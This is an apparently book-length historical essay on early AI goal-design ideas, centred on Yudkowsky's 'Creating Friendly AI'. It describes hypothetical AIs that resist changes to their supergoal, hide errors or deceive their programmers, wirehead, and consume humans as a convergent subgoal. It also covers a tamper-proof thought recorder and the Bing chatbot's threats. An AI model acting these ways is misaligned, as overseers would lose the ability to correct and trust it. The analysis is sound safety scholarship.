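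If people build the machine first, they need it to answer honestly, so they must already have given it at least one goal they can rely on. They also have to decide whether to believe its answer. Learning from examples requires less trust, since people choose the examples and can test the theory on new cases. But many theories fit any set of examples, and they may disagree most about situations no human has faced, which a superhuman mind is likely to create.

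In the 1990s Yudkowsky believed that the Powers would discover the meaning of life, which was a bolder version of Good's approach. Good's machine would report its answer to people, whereas a Power would act on it. Good thought only that nobody could rule the approach out, while Yudkowsky based his plans on it. "Ethical Machines" appeared in a specialist volume and there is no sign that Yudkowsky knew it, so it is another precedent rather than a known source.

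Nick Bostrom thought more about the values a machine starts with. In his 1997 paper "Predictions from Philosophy?", he urged philosophers to work on questions that technology was making urgent, including questions about superintelligence. "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) was mainly about hardware and when superintelligence might arrive. His most useful remark on goals was in a 1998 reply to Vinge, where he said that anyone who can influence a superintelligence's values can influence the outcome.

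Yudkowsky almost certainly read Bostrom's remark, since Hanson published it alongside Yudkowsky's own comment. But at the time he expected a superintelligence to abandon any arbitrary values its makers had given it. The remark became useful to him only when he stopped relying on that expectation, and its influence on him is at most probable. Bostrom had explained why the starting values matter, but not which ones to choose or how to build them in.

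### Rules and side effects

Most proposals in the public discussion involved rules like Asimov's. Vinge called the Asimov dream "a wonderful one" and imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every "safe wish" and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He added "whatever that means" after "safe wish", which raises the difficulty that Wiener had described. His main objection was that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would lead people to prefer the dangerous version.

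That holds if the rules work against what the machine would otherwise do. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI that wants to be Friendly does not have to fight itself, and he expected the extra programming to take at most a tenth of the effort needed for the rest of the AI. This directly answered Vinge's problem, but the estimate came from an untested theory.

Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems specialist, examined Asimov's Laws as if they were an engineering specification in a two-part article for the magazine *Computer* in 1993 and 1994. To obey the Laws, a robot must decide who counts as human and what counts as harm, predict the results of acting and of doing nothing, and weigh harm to one person against harm to another. All of this takes judgement, which the Laws were supposed to replace. Clarke concluded from Asimov's own stories that no set of rules can reliably constrain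 robots.

Clarke also proposed additions to the Laws to fill some of the gaps, including a law of procreation, under which a robot may not help to design or make another robot unless the new one is also subject to the Laws. This law matters for a seed AI because an AI that rewrites itself is in effect making its own successor. Clarke did not address the harder problem of how a robot could be sure that its successor would obey the Laws.

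Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, made the most precise proposal of the period in "The First Law of Robotics" (1994), subtitled "a call to arms". They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers could make them safe. Their concern was that software agents that plan a series of actions to reach a goal might do serious damage as a side effect. For example, an agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent might do so by deleting irreplaceable files.

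Their remedy was to let the user add conditions that the agent must not disturb. Suppose that a plan has *n* steps, that *w*₀ is the state of the world at the start, and that *w*ⱼ is its state after step *j*. A plan does not disturb a condition *C* if, for every instance of *C*,

if it is true in *w*₀, it is also true in *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ.

For example, let *C* be "this file is on the disk or on tape". The agent may copy a file to tape and then delete the original, because a copy exists at every step, but it may not delete a file that has no copy. Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker request, to restore a condition, which lets the agent disturb it temporarily.

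An ordinary planning program can check these conditions, so the design can be implemented, but it has limits. The user has to think of every condition that matters. If *C* covers only people's lives, a plan that locks everybody up would satisfy it. The agent can avoid only the side effects that its model of the world predicts. The conditions restrict what the agent does, not what it allows to happen, so they leave out Asimov's clause about harm through inaction. The agent cannot rewrite its own code, and nothing in the method would stop a self-improving program from dropping the conditions.

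In his glossary, Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure "subgoal stomp", in which a step towards one goal ruins a more important one. His simplest example is putting on shoes before socks. He did not refer to Clarke or to Weld and Etzioni, who had written about similar problems before him. His complaint about the existing discussion is less fair than it sounds, because although all three started from Asimov's Laws, Clarke explained why such laws fail, and Weld and Etzioni turned a vague rule into something a program could check.

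### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge also mentioned a principle that he attributed to Good and called the Meta-Golden Rule, paraphrasing it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but could not find it in Good's writings, and he asked readers for help.

Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in the rule because, as he put it, the "game-theoretic payoff" is hard to articulate. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that two equals meet repeatedly. Each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 5 in that round, but the other then stops cooperating and each gets 1 a round from then on. If *d* is the chance that there will be another round, cooperating is worth

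3 / (1 − *d*)

and exploiting is worth

5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when *d* is a half or more. But if one player is so much stronger that the other cannot stop cooperating, the stronger one gets 5 points in every round, for a total of 5 / (1 − *d*), and exploitation always scores higher.

A reason to be kind has to come from elsewhere. A superhuman mind might suspect that still greater minds exist, and take its own conduct as evidence of how they would treat it. Vinge suggested something like this when he wrote that if we could follow the rule, that might indicate something about "the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". Otherwise the mind must simply care about weaker creatures, and its designers need to know how to make it care. Yudkowsky would have read about the rule in Vinge's essay, but he wanted an AI that was altruistic whether or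 not altruism benefited it, so the rule could not have helped him much.

### Hall's machines with a conscience

Hall was a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher and, like Yudkowsky, a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), Hall also discussed the Meta-Golden Rule and suggested that Vinge himself might deserve credit for it, since nobody could find it in Good's work.

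Hall argued that people learn a moral code much as they learn a language. The brain has structures that predispose it to learn such codes and limit which ones it can learn, so different cultures' codes have much in common. A code makes people act against their apparent self-interest and common sense. Groups with useful codes grow, conquer others or attract imitators, while groups with bad ones shrink. Hall thought the codes could be "smarter than the people are" because they had evolved to deal with long-term effects that nobody understood.

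Hall then asked what would make intelligent machines behave well towards us. He thought it would be useless to program them to treat humans as a special case, because machines smarter than we are would find the loopholes or reprogram themselves, and would soon abandon theories "obviously rigged for our benefit." They needed an ethics that was as valuable to them as to us, held in place by something like a conscience. If people left the machines to evolve one, Hall expected many societies of AIs to destroy themselves through fighting before some of them found a good code, and he did not want to wait for that.

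Beyond safety, Hall believed that if people can build machines that are morally better than humans, they have a duty to do so. He also adapted the philosopher John Rawls's test of a just society, which is whether people would choose it without knowing their place in it. In Hall's version, they might turn out to be robots, which makes a world full of robot servants look less attractive.

The arithmetic illustrates a difficulty with Hall's case for conscience. Moral codes benefit members of a group because they need one another's cooperation. Machines that live among their equals may well find a code useful, but it need not protect humans, who would have little to offer them. Hall pointed out that existing codes recognise degrees of moral standing, as with children, so a machine code could have a place for us, but he gave no reason why it must. He also presented no design, and thought that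 people first had to understand their own moral sense in technical detail. He claimed that there had been "virtually no research in machine ethics at all", although his own references include a few papers, such as James Gips's "Towards the Ethical Robot".

Voss, another Senior Associate, replied with the essay "Ethics for Transhumans". In his summary of it, *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, he accused Hall of using vague and shifting definitions and of confusing description with prescription. Voss thought that people could derive a morality by reason, and that Hall was wrong to condemn self-interest and common sense. He also complained that Hall had neither clearly defined nor justified his underlying goal, the dynamism of the group.

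Voss's last objection is his best, because an account of how codes survive does not show that the surviving codes are good. A society can be both dynamic and cruel. The objection matters even more for machines, because a civilisation of AIs could be extremely dynamic with no humans in it. But appealing to reason does not settle what an AI should want, as Yudkowsky's attempts to derive a goal for the Powers had shown.

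Yudkowsky knew both essays by June 2001, and he may have heard Hall's argument a year earlier. According to the Foresight Institute's notice *"Ethics for Machines" paper*, Drexler strongly recommended the paper, and Hall thanked people who had discussed a draft at Foresight's "Confronting Singularity" gathering. Hall's references include a magazine article of 13 May 2000, and on 18 May Yudkowsky was hoping to take the new version of CaTAI to a Foresight meeting, probably the same gathering. If it was, and he attended, he was among people discussing the ethics of machines about four months before he began his subpaper on Friendly AI.

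Anything he took from Hall is harder to identify. He had opposed built-in laws since 1996, so he did not need Hall to persuade him that they would fail. He credited the contrast between imposed rules and a good nature to *The Tao Is Silent* by the logician Raymond Smullyan, who finds a similar contrast between Western and Eastern moral philosophy. Yudkowsky's wish to base Friendliness on the mental machinery that all humans share resembles Hall's idea of a common structure beneath moral codes, but Cosmides and Tooby, whom he praised in the same appendix, are at least as likely a source. Hall's essay probably mattered more as a sign that others at Foresight took the subject seriously than as a source of ideas.

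### The state of the problem in 2000

Early in 2001, a few months before the launch of *Creating Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin published his own proposal. He wanted to build simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then to make what they learned the basic motive of more powerful machines. This was closer to a working mechanism than anything Good or Hall had offered. But a machine with this motive may come to pursue the appearance of happiness rather than happiness itself, which would be one of Wiener's imitations of a purpose. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard called for a political movement to regulate the motives of such machines, whereas Yudkowsky opposed regulation. Hibbard is unlikely to have been a source for Yudkowsky's basic idea, because Yudkowsky was already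 drafting his text by January 2001.

The table covers what people had stated by the end of 2000 and leaves out Hibbard. An overlooked article could change its last two rows.

| Part of the problem | Who had stated it | How far they got | Yudkowsky's debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine may pursue the purpose stated and not the one meant | Wiener, Minsky | Warning | Precedent |
| People's goals are themselves unclear | Minsky | Warning | Precedent |
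| A superhuman machine can get round switches and locks | Good, Vinge | Warning with detailed arguments | Probable, from Vinge |
| A mind that did not evolve may lack our competitive drives | Vinge | A brief remark | Probable |
| A superintelligence's starting values shape the outcome | Bostrom | A brief argument | Probable at most |
| Fixed rules will fail | Clarke, Vinge, Hall | Detailed analysis | His own view by 1996; he later read Hall |
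| An agent should avoid harmful side effects | Weld and Etzioni | Formal method for simple agents | Precedent |
| A machine might work out ethics for us | Good | Two suggestions | Precedent |
| Each new machine must keep the rules of the last | Clarke | Requirement without a method | Precedent |
| How a mind that rewrites itself can keep its goals | Nobody found | No method | None found |
| How an AI can notice and correct a mistake in the goals its programmers gave it | Nobody found | No method | None found |

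## What Creating Friendly AI proposed in 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* proposed answers to two problems that nobody seems to have solved before 2001: how a mind that rewrites itself can keep its goals, and how it can notice that its programmers gave it the wrong ones. An early chapter, "Beyond Anthropomorphism," first went through the human traits that an AI would lack, because Yudkowsky thought novels and films had taught people to fear rebellion, which he considered the wrong danger.

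### Selfishness as an evolved trait

*Creating Friendly AI* uses the example of someone punching an AI on the nose. A human would tense up and hit back without thinking, because evolution gave humans that reflex. Yudkowsky imagined a young AI concluding only that it should not stand in that spot again. An AI that knew something about people might work out that the human had meant to hit it, and ask him to stop wanting to. To invent retaliation, it would need to understand that a person can be its opponent, as in chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. It would also need a goal that hitting back would serve.

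Yudkowsky took this way of thinking from evolutionary psychology, above all from Cosmides and Tooby, who in 1992 described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An animal carries out many separate tendencies that happened to help its ancestors, without working out how to leave the most descendants. Yudkowsky's example is an imaginary creature that does best when it reaches the number 67. It has one reflex for adding 5 to 62 and another for adding 4 to 63, but it adds 8, not 6, to 61 because its ancestors never acquired the right reflex.

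On this view, human emotions are reflexes for life in small groups, and each depends on many parts that evolved together. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction published on Ray Kurzweil's website in May 2001, compares the chance of such machinery arising in a program by itself to the chance of pepperoni pizzas growing on palm trees.

The most important missing trait is selfishness, by which Yudkowsky meant any goal system centred on the self. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it built human motives around "I". An AI would look after its own memory and processors because they were useful, but it need not value them for their own sake. He thought nobody could keep a selfish mind enslaved, especially one that could rewrite itself, so the whole project depended on AIs not being selfish unless a designer made them so.

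Yudkowsky also explained self-serving belief as a product of evolution. He imagined four equally able people who want to lead a tribe. The first admits that he wants the privileges. The second wants to help the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone. The third wants the privileges and lies that he is the best candidate. The fourth wants to help, and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far better than the others. Because the tribe has evolved to detect lies, the fourth gathers the most supporters, and over many generations selection favours people who sincerely overrate themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers had suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, and the idea was familiar in evolutionary psychology by the time Yudkowsky used it.

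Yudkowsky thought unconditional Friendliness would be safer than Friendliness that depended on how humans treated the AI, and no harder to build. Some people had concluded that we should treat AIs well so that they will treat us well in return. Yudkowsky mentions Tit for Tat, the strategy of returning good for good and harm for harm that Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton had studied. His recommended reading includes *The Origins of Virtue* (1996), in which Matt Ridley explains how selection among individuals can produce cooperation. But reciprocal bargains hold only between rough equals, and Yudkowsky worried that a superintelligence that merely returned favours might give humanity only 1 per cent of the galaxy.

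Yudkowsky also rejected the idea, natural on a mailing list devoted to free markets, that a society of selfish AIs would outcompete a society of Friendly ones. He argued that Friendly AIs could trade with each other whenever trade worked best. They could also cooperate in ways that selfish AIs cannot, because selfish AIs can only use arrangements that benefit each participant.

Yudkowsky inherited this account of human nature. Vinge had already suggested that a mind without our evolutionary past might be more benign than we are. Yudkowsky's contribution was to ask what an AI would need in order to have each of the traits.

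### From "not evolved" to "absent"

The argument holds better for an AI's instincts than for its behaviour. An AI with no instinct for self-preservation may still protect itself, because it can achieve little once destroyed. Yudkowsky recognised this, and called such aims "convergent subgoals" because they follow from many different supergoals. An AI with almost any long-term aim has reason to become more capable and to ensure that something with the same aim exists in the future. It would also gain at least a little by turning all the matter in the Solar System, including human bodies, into computers or tools. Unless its goals cover the people already there, it has no reason not to do this.

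Such an AI would kill everyone without any ill will. Steve Omohundro made a similar argument about "basic AI drives" in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it under the name "instrumental convergence". It is now one of the best-known arguments in the field. Yudkowsky's 2001 version appears in a subsection about ways a goal system can fail. He added, correctly, that a convergent subgoal has no "magical power" to defeat a Friendly supergoal, but this means the supergoal has to be right.

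An AI would also lack humans' good instincts. Other instincts and a sense of the absurd limit human selfishness. Yudkowsky warned that an AI given self-interest as its only supergoal would be selfish the way a bacterium is.

Yudkowsky also considered whether developers might breed selfishness into AIs by evolving them. He argued that a selfish AI has no advantage if developers test each AI separately on a problem. To reproduce human self-deception, he wrote, they would have to let AIs compete, form alliances, lie, and reveal their real beliefs through something like a facial expression.

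Yudkowsky mentioned only in a footnote that an AI could also pick up human traits from human writing. A fairly stupid AI, he wrote, might find the idea of punching back in human literature, but it might just as easily try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it. Companies now train language models to predict enormous amounts of human text, and in February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a reporter. These outputs don't show that the program felt anything, but they do show that software can behave in humanlike ways even when nobody wrote code specifically to produce that behaviour.

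### One supergoal

A Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's design has a single supergoal, which is Friendliness. Everything else it wants, including its own improvement, is a subgoal that it wants only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to Friendliness. If an event *E* leads to an outcome *A* with probability *P*, then

desirability of *E* = *P* × desirability of *A*.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an action is worth 14.81 more than its alternative, so an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action is worth 12.29. If the prediction that the event will lead to the action turns out to be wrong, the event stops being desirable. Similarly, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes things wet will set fire to the sponge, and will stop when it learns that fire doesn't make things wet.

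Yudkowsky insisted that Friendliness does not overrule the other goals in such a system, because the AI has no desire to take an action that doesn't lead to Friendliness. He called this a "cleanly" Friendly system, and wanted the AI to regard it as the ideal even if practical programming had to depart from it.

Yudkowsky took most of this from earlier work. Early AI programs already broke goals into subgoals, and he names Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks around in response to typed English, as the standard example. The rule for choosing actions is ordinary decision theory, which he had used in *The Plan to Singularity*. He added a rule that programmers must never give the AI as a supergoal something that they themselves want only as a means. For example, if they want the AI to spend its early years improving itself, they should work out why, presumably because a more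 capable Friendly AI could help more people, and give the AI that reason instead of making self-improvement a goal in its own right.

This rule is meant to prevent one kind of subgoal stomp, such as an AI using up the Solar System to prove a theorem. If the proof is the AI's only supergoal, nothing is wrong from its point of view. Its programmers wanted the proof for a reason, and wanted many other things more, but included none of that in its goals.

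A subgoal stomp can also happen when an AI with the right supergoal does not look far enough ahead. An AI may understand gravity and human bodies and still drop a refrigerator on someone from a third-floor window if it gives the action as little thought as opening a bottle. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI use quick rules of thumb to suggest plans and then check each finished plan. A simple test, such as how many grams of matter the plan affects, would identify the plans that needed a thorough search for bad consequences.

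Yudkowsky expected the AI to make fewer mistakes as it grew more intelligent, and he counted on harmless mistakes to serve as early warnings. He also described how this could fail. An error could wipe out the goal system while the AI was too immature to find it, the programmers could miss it, and by the time its effects appeared, the AI could be clever enough to hide them.

### Learning without pleasure or pain

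People often asked Yudkowsky whether an AI would need pleasure and pain to learn. He replied that probability theory could largely take their place. Suppose an AI has the goal of making a loud noise, which is worth 100 points. It has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. During a storm it observes that flashes of light come before loud noises, and it assigns an 80 per cent probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause noises 95 per cent of the time. It flashes the monitor, losing 1 point, and no noise follows.

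Of every 100 possible worlds, the hypothesis is true in 80, and in 4 of those the noise fails to come anyway. In the other 20 the hypothesis is false and the noise doesn't come. After one failure only those 24 worlds remain possible, so the probability that the hypothesis is true drops from 80 per cent to 4/24, or about 17 per cent. After another failure it is about 1 per cent. The expected gain is then too small to justify the action, and the AI gives up the useless habit without feeling any frustration.

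The same arithmetic can make a subgoal very persistent. People worried that an AI that was curious only as a means to Friendliness would lose its curiosity after a few disappointments. Yudkowsky proposed telling it, with 98 per cent confidence, that curiosity succeeds only about once in a thousand tries but brings a huge benefit when it does. The AI's confidence would then drop to 95 per cent only after 947 failures in a row, and to 1 per cent only after 8,483.

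Yudkowsky could not find this idea in the literature, but he doubted that it was new and asked readers to tell him what to search for. Statisticians had studied how to choose actions while learning from their results since a 1933 paper by William Thompson, so Yudkowsky had rediscovered an existing idea.

The single supergoal also supports Yudkowsky's answer to wireheading, in which an AI only raises its own score. He argued that an AI that wants to help people would try to prevent that future. In a cleanly Friendly system, the part that registers success is a subgoal, useful only while it registers correctly. He still took wireheading seriously as a fault, since a malfunction is more likely to make an AI value something inside itself than a random object in the outside world.

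### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the problem of building a Friendly AI into three parts. Friendship content is what the AI must know to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is its ability to learn such things, and structure is whatever makes it want to learn them. He considered only structure specific to Friendly AI. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest part, but that anyone able to build an AI worth worrying about would already have solved most of it, since the AI would also have to learn facts.

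Yudkowsky had little patience with people who drew up lists of prohibitions. He thought that with a good enough structure, the programmers might not need a formal theory of what is right. The AI could ask them about real and imaginary cases and the reasons for their answers, then generalise. He compared the structure to a funnel through which programmers pour moral knowledge into an AI that wants to receive it.

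Yudkowsky summarized Friendliness content for other people as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The book's working assumption is "volition-based Friendliness", under which an AI should not do to people what they do not want, should try to prevent such things when it sees them happening, and should try to fulfil people's requests. On this view, death is bad because the person who dies does not want to die.

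Yudkowsky argued that some apparent moral disputes are really about facts. He imagined a country where two parties fight over whether cars should drive on the left or the right. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would choose whichever side was safer.

Yudkowsky's use of volition as the standard is close to the Extropian principle of self-ownership, which very probably influenced him. He presented the standard as an assumption and expected the AI to be able to discuss every other factor in human ethics. The standard does not settle what to do when wishes conflict, or who counts as having wishes. These difficulties become less urgent only if the other two parts of the scheme work.

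### Programmers' statements as evidence

According to *Creating Friendly AI*, a young AI cannot see for itself why many habits are useful, so its programmers have to tell it. Yudkowsky called these statements programmer affirmations, and wanted the AI to treat the typed words as observations from which it could draw conclusions.

His example is the sentence "curiosity leads to discoveries". The AI starts by giving this a probability of 10 per cent. It believes that if the claim is true, the programmers will make it 90 per cent of the time, and that if it is false, they will make it 0.01 per cent of the time. After they make it, the probability is

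(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) = 99.9%.

The statement is convincing mainly because the programmers would rarely make it if it were false. If they made it in 1 per cent of the cases where it was false, it would raise the probability to only 91 per cent. Programmers therefore make their statements less convincing whenever they exaggerate. If a fifth of the statements they call 99 per cent certain turn out to be wrong, the AI will learn to treat "99 per cent" as meaning "80 per cent".

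Yudkowsky admitted an "unfortunate circularity" in this, because the AI's belief that its programmers are reliable also comes from the programmers. It can test their reliability by checking their statements, but an AI that began by assuming those statements were worthless might never accept any assurance to the contrary. He wanted affirmations to be temporary. The AI would gradually confirm, correct or drop them from its own experience, until it understood each one well enough to have invented it.

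Bayes's theorem dates from the eighteenth century, and the idea of teaching a machine by telling it things goes back at least to John McCarthy's "advice taker," a program he proposed in 1958 that people would improve by making statements to it. The program would have taken those statements as premises. Yudkowsky adapted the idea by having the AI estimate how likely the speaker was to be wrong.

### Goals as hypotheses

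The book's most important step was to extend this treatment from facts to the supergoal itself. *What is Friendly AI?* explains this by analogy. A simple program may store the fact that the sky is blue with no record of where it came from, so somebody has to edit the program to change it. A more sophisticated AI knows that it believes the sky is blue because a programmer said so. If the programmer says the next day that the sky changes colour at night, the AI has good reason to revise its belief.

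An AI can revise its goals in the same way only if it regards them as possibly wrong. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a self-modifying AI in a car factory whose fixed supergoal is to paint cars green. If the factory switches to red, the AI will resist having its supergoal changed, because it predicts that it would then paint fewer cars green. It will also resist any attempt to make its goals less rigid. The article does not assume that the AI is malicious or proud, only that it judges each change by its current supergoal.

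Yudkowsky's remedy was external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its current supergoal as an uncertain description of something outside itself, the real content of Friendliness. Both what the programmers say and what they originally wrote are evidence about that content. Their corrections help the AI learn what it was already trying to do.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Programmers have given an AI an instruction, and the AI has found a plan that fulfils it to the letter. If they meant the instruction literally, the plan is worth +1. If they did not, it is worth −1,000. The AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they meant it literally, so the plan's expected value is

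0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −99.1.

A system certain that its stated goal is correct ignores the second possibility, values the plan at +1 and carries it out. A system that treats the goal as uncertain considers both possibilities. Suppose it can ask the programmers, who will answer truthfully, and that asking subtracts 0.1 from the value of the result. If they say yes, it carries out the plan, and if they say no, it does nothing, which is worth 0. Asking is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it asks.

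| Chance that the programmers meant the goal literally | Value of acting at once | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −99.1 | 0.80 |
| 99% | −9.01 | 0.89 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | 0.90 |
| 99.99% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 99.999% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The system should ask even at a probability of 99.9 per cent, because the possible harm is so large. If the programmers' answers are wrong 1 per cent of the time, a single yes is not enough, because it raises the probability from 90 to about 99.89 per cent and the plan is still worth about −0.12. A second yes, if its errors are independent of the first, raises the value to 0.99.

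The last row of the table shows that the system stops asking once it is sure enough, even if it has no good reason to be sure. The calculation also works only if the system has thought of the possibility that makes the plan worth −1,000. If every interpretation it considers is wrong, its uncertainty about which one is right doesn't account for the correct interpretation.

The idea of treating a supergoal as a hypothesis about something outside the AI seems to be Yudkowsky's own. The philosopher Ted Lockhart published a book in 2000 about how people should act when they are unsure what is right, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky knew the book. The idea more likely grew out of his own interim goal systems of 1998, whose AI also began without knowing the right goal. In 1998, though, he expected the AI to discover a moral truth on its own, while in 2001 people were its main source of evidence.

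### Why he rejected imposed laws

Yudkowsky had opposed anything like Asimov's Laws since 1996, when he feared they would stop a Power from doing right. By 2001 he also objected on engineering grounds, arguing that a self-modifying AI can change any part of itself, so a feature lasts only if the AI sees a reason to keep it.

Suppose someone replaces an AI's fast sorting method with a slow one and erases its memory of the change. Because the AI wants to work efficiently, it will eventually notice and reinvent the fast method. An artificial restriction has no such support from the AI's goals. If programmers write special code that makes the AI believe the sky is green whatever its camera shows, the AI will eventually notice the anomaly and correct it. The programmers would then have to add restrictions to protect the first one, and more to stop the AI from thinking about any of them. Yudkowsky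 called this the "Adversarial Swamp", in which every gain in the AI's intelligence becomes a threat to the people who built it.

This argument is convincing for restrictions that conflict with the rest of the system, but it does not apply to an arbitrary supergoal. Nothing in the factory AI conflicts with painting cars green, so it has no reason to remove that goal. A self-modifying AI is therefore likely to remove bad inhibitions but keep bad supergoals. It will correct its supergoal only if it already regards that supergoal as open to correction, so the argument against laws depends on external reference semantics, or something like it, working.

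Like Yudkowsky, Hall distrusted imposed rules. But Hall wanted a code that would be valuable to the machines themselves, whereas Yudkowsky wanted machines that did not need to benefit from one.

### Unity of will

As an alternative to control, Yudkowsky proposed "unity of will", in which the programmers and the AI reach the same decisions because they want the same things. This is difficult between humans. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", she hears advice to look out for Sally Smith, because listeners put themselves in the speaker's place. But two people discussing whether a third can be trusted may well agree. Yudkowsky thought that an AI whose goals did not centre on itself could discuss its own reliability with the same detachment.

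Creating Friendly AI argued that a Friendly AI shown the design of another young AI would probably recommend safeguards, because the design was new and untested, and that it should recommend the same safeguards for itself. One of these was the "poor man's flight recorder", which would keep a readable record of the AI's thoughts in storage that the AI could not alter. If a later version of the AI decided to deceive its programmers, the record would contain that decision before the deception began.

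To understand this safeguard, and to rebuild it if somebody deleted it, the AI must know that the programmers form a picture of it from what they can observe, compare this with their better picture of Friendliness, and make corrections. It must also know that hiding something breaks this process, and that a future version of itself might go wrong and want to hide. Yudkowsky admitted that giving the AI this knowledge would take a lot of work, but thought it worthwhile because an AI that understood the reason for the safeguard could apply it to cases the programmers had not foreseen. For example, it would see that it should not disable the interface through which they make changes.

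The AI and its programmers could still disagree. Yudkowsky compared such disagreements to a dispute over whether the sky is sea-green or turquoise, which better observation will eventually settle. If the AI expects such agreement, it can defer to the programmers for now and record its own opinion for later. But this works only for questions that further information would settle, and his critics on the mailing list had doubted that moral questions were among them. He also accepted that the AI would have reason to object strongly if it thought the programmers were about to make an irreversible mistake.

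Yudkowsky's use of selfishness here appears to be new. He drew on evolutionary psychology to explain why controlling another person is a struggle, and concluded that overseeing an AI need not be a struggle. This conclusion fails if the AI has the wrong supergoal, because even an unselfish AI would then have a reason to hide, which is the case the recorder is meant for.

### Ethical injunctions

Yudkowsky uses "injunction" to mean a rule, such as always leaving for the airport half an hour early, that a mind follows even when doing so looks like a mistake in a particular case. An ethical injunction has no exceptions, because a mind that breaks it is more likely to be wrong than right. His main example is the rule that an AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers.

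In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argues that if an AI concludes it should hide something from its programmers, it should treat that conclusion as a sign that something has gone wrong. His argument uses the same arithmetic as a medical example elsewhere in the book. If 1 per cent of people have a cancer, and a test detects 98 per cent of cases but also comes up positive for 10 per cent of healthy people, only about 9 per cent of people who test positive have the cancer. Similarly, suppose that hiding something from the programmers is right in 1 per cent of the cases where the question comes up, and that the AI recognises 98 per cent of these but wrongly approves of hiding in 10 per cent of the others. When it concludes that it should hide something, it is right only about 9 per cent of the time.

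Yudkowsky applied this to people as well. He thought "the end does not justify the means" was good advice, even though it sounds like a paradox because only an end could justify the means. His reason was that people who believed that an end justified their means have usually been wrong.

A superintelligence might face situations in which hiding something was right, so the rule against it should eventually lapse. But a young AI that decides it has outgrown the rule has probably malfunctioned. Yudkowsky proposed letting the AI ignore the rule once it had superhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He thought this was safe because an AI, unlike a person, is not tempted to overrate itself when a rule is inconvenient. But an AI could still overrate itself if its method of measuring its own intelligence were faulty.

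Yudkowsky also conceded that an AI that no longer cared about Friendliness would not care about the injunction either. The injunction's main use was to give the AI a reason, while it was still Friendly, to help with safeguards against what it might become.

Ethics has long included absolute rules, and the justification also has a precedent. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued in 1981 that people should normally follow simple moral principles because they reason badly in the heat of the moment. Yudkowsky adapted this justification to a mind that can estimate its own error rate and help build the device that enforces the rule.

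### Wisdom tournaments

Yudkowsky thought much human wisdom came from coping with human weakness. People invented the scientific method, for instance, partly because they are prone to defend their own opinions. A mind without these weaknesses might never develop the corresponding strengths, and might then fail when it met a problem its designers had not foreseen.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should test itself under handicaps, in what he called wisdom tournaments. The AI would work out what it would have done without certain safeguards or knowledge, or with false information, faulty hardware or "an instinct to kill and destroy". If it would have failed, it would look for a general method that would have prevented the failure. The method had to be one the AI could plausibly have had at the time, so that it could not pass by memorising the answer.

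Running a murderous version of the AI to see what it does is dangerous, and Yudkowsky admitted he was not sure how to do it safely. His best idea was a "shadowself" inside the AI. The real AI could see and halt the shadowself's thoughts, but the shadowself could not see the real AI's thoughts. He wanted one layer of safeguards for problems twice as bad as expected and another for problems ten times as bad. If the inner layer ever failed, he thought the AI should stop the tournaments, perhaps for good.

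This proposal appears to be new. It resembles the later practice of "red teaming", in which developers attack their own models to find weaknesses, but in red teaming the attackers are usually other people or other programs.

### Correcting the standard itself

All of this still leaves the programmers as the main authority on what is right, but Yudkowsky told designers to assume that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors. He wrote that, ideally, if someone later published a book called *Creating Friendlier AI* with an altogether better philosophy, the AI should be able to redesign itself along those lines. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would act rightly even if all its programmers were wrong about what to do.

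Shaper/anchor semantics is Yudkowsky's account of how an AI could learn to choose between moral views. Shapers are the influences that move people from one view to another as they grow up, such as a dislike of inconsistency, obvious bias or factual mistakes. Anchors are judgements that constrain reasoning. If an argument concludes that people should be killed, for example, that is a reason to suspect the argument. An AI that knows the shapers behind its programmers' opinions can correct those opinions by the programmers' own standards. If a programmer is secretly ashamed of something he put into the goal system, it conflicts with what he told the AI about good ways to decide, so the AI can discount it.

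Causal validity semantics goes further and lets the AI question everything in itself, including its code. The AI examines what caused each of its goals and rules, because a goal or rule can be no more valid than its cause. A programmer's careful thought about what would help people is a good cause for a line of code, unlike a stray particle that flips a bit in memory or a short circuit in the system that registers success.

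In *Creating Friendly AI*, a line of code has no special authority and counts only as evidence that some programmer thought it should be there. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer who wants to give the AI a sudden craving for ice cream can't do so by writing it into the source code, unless typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" would also have worked.

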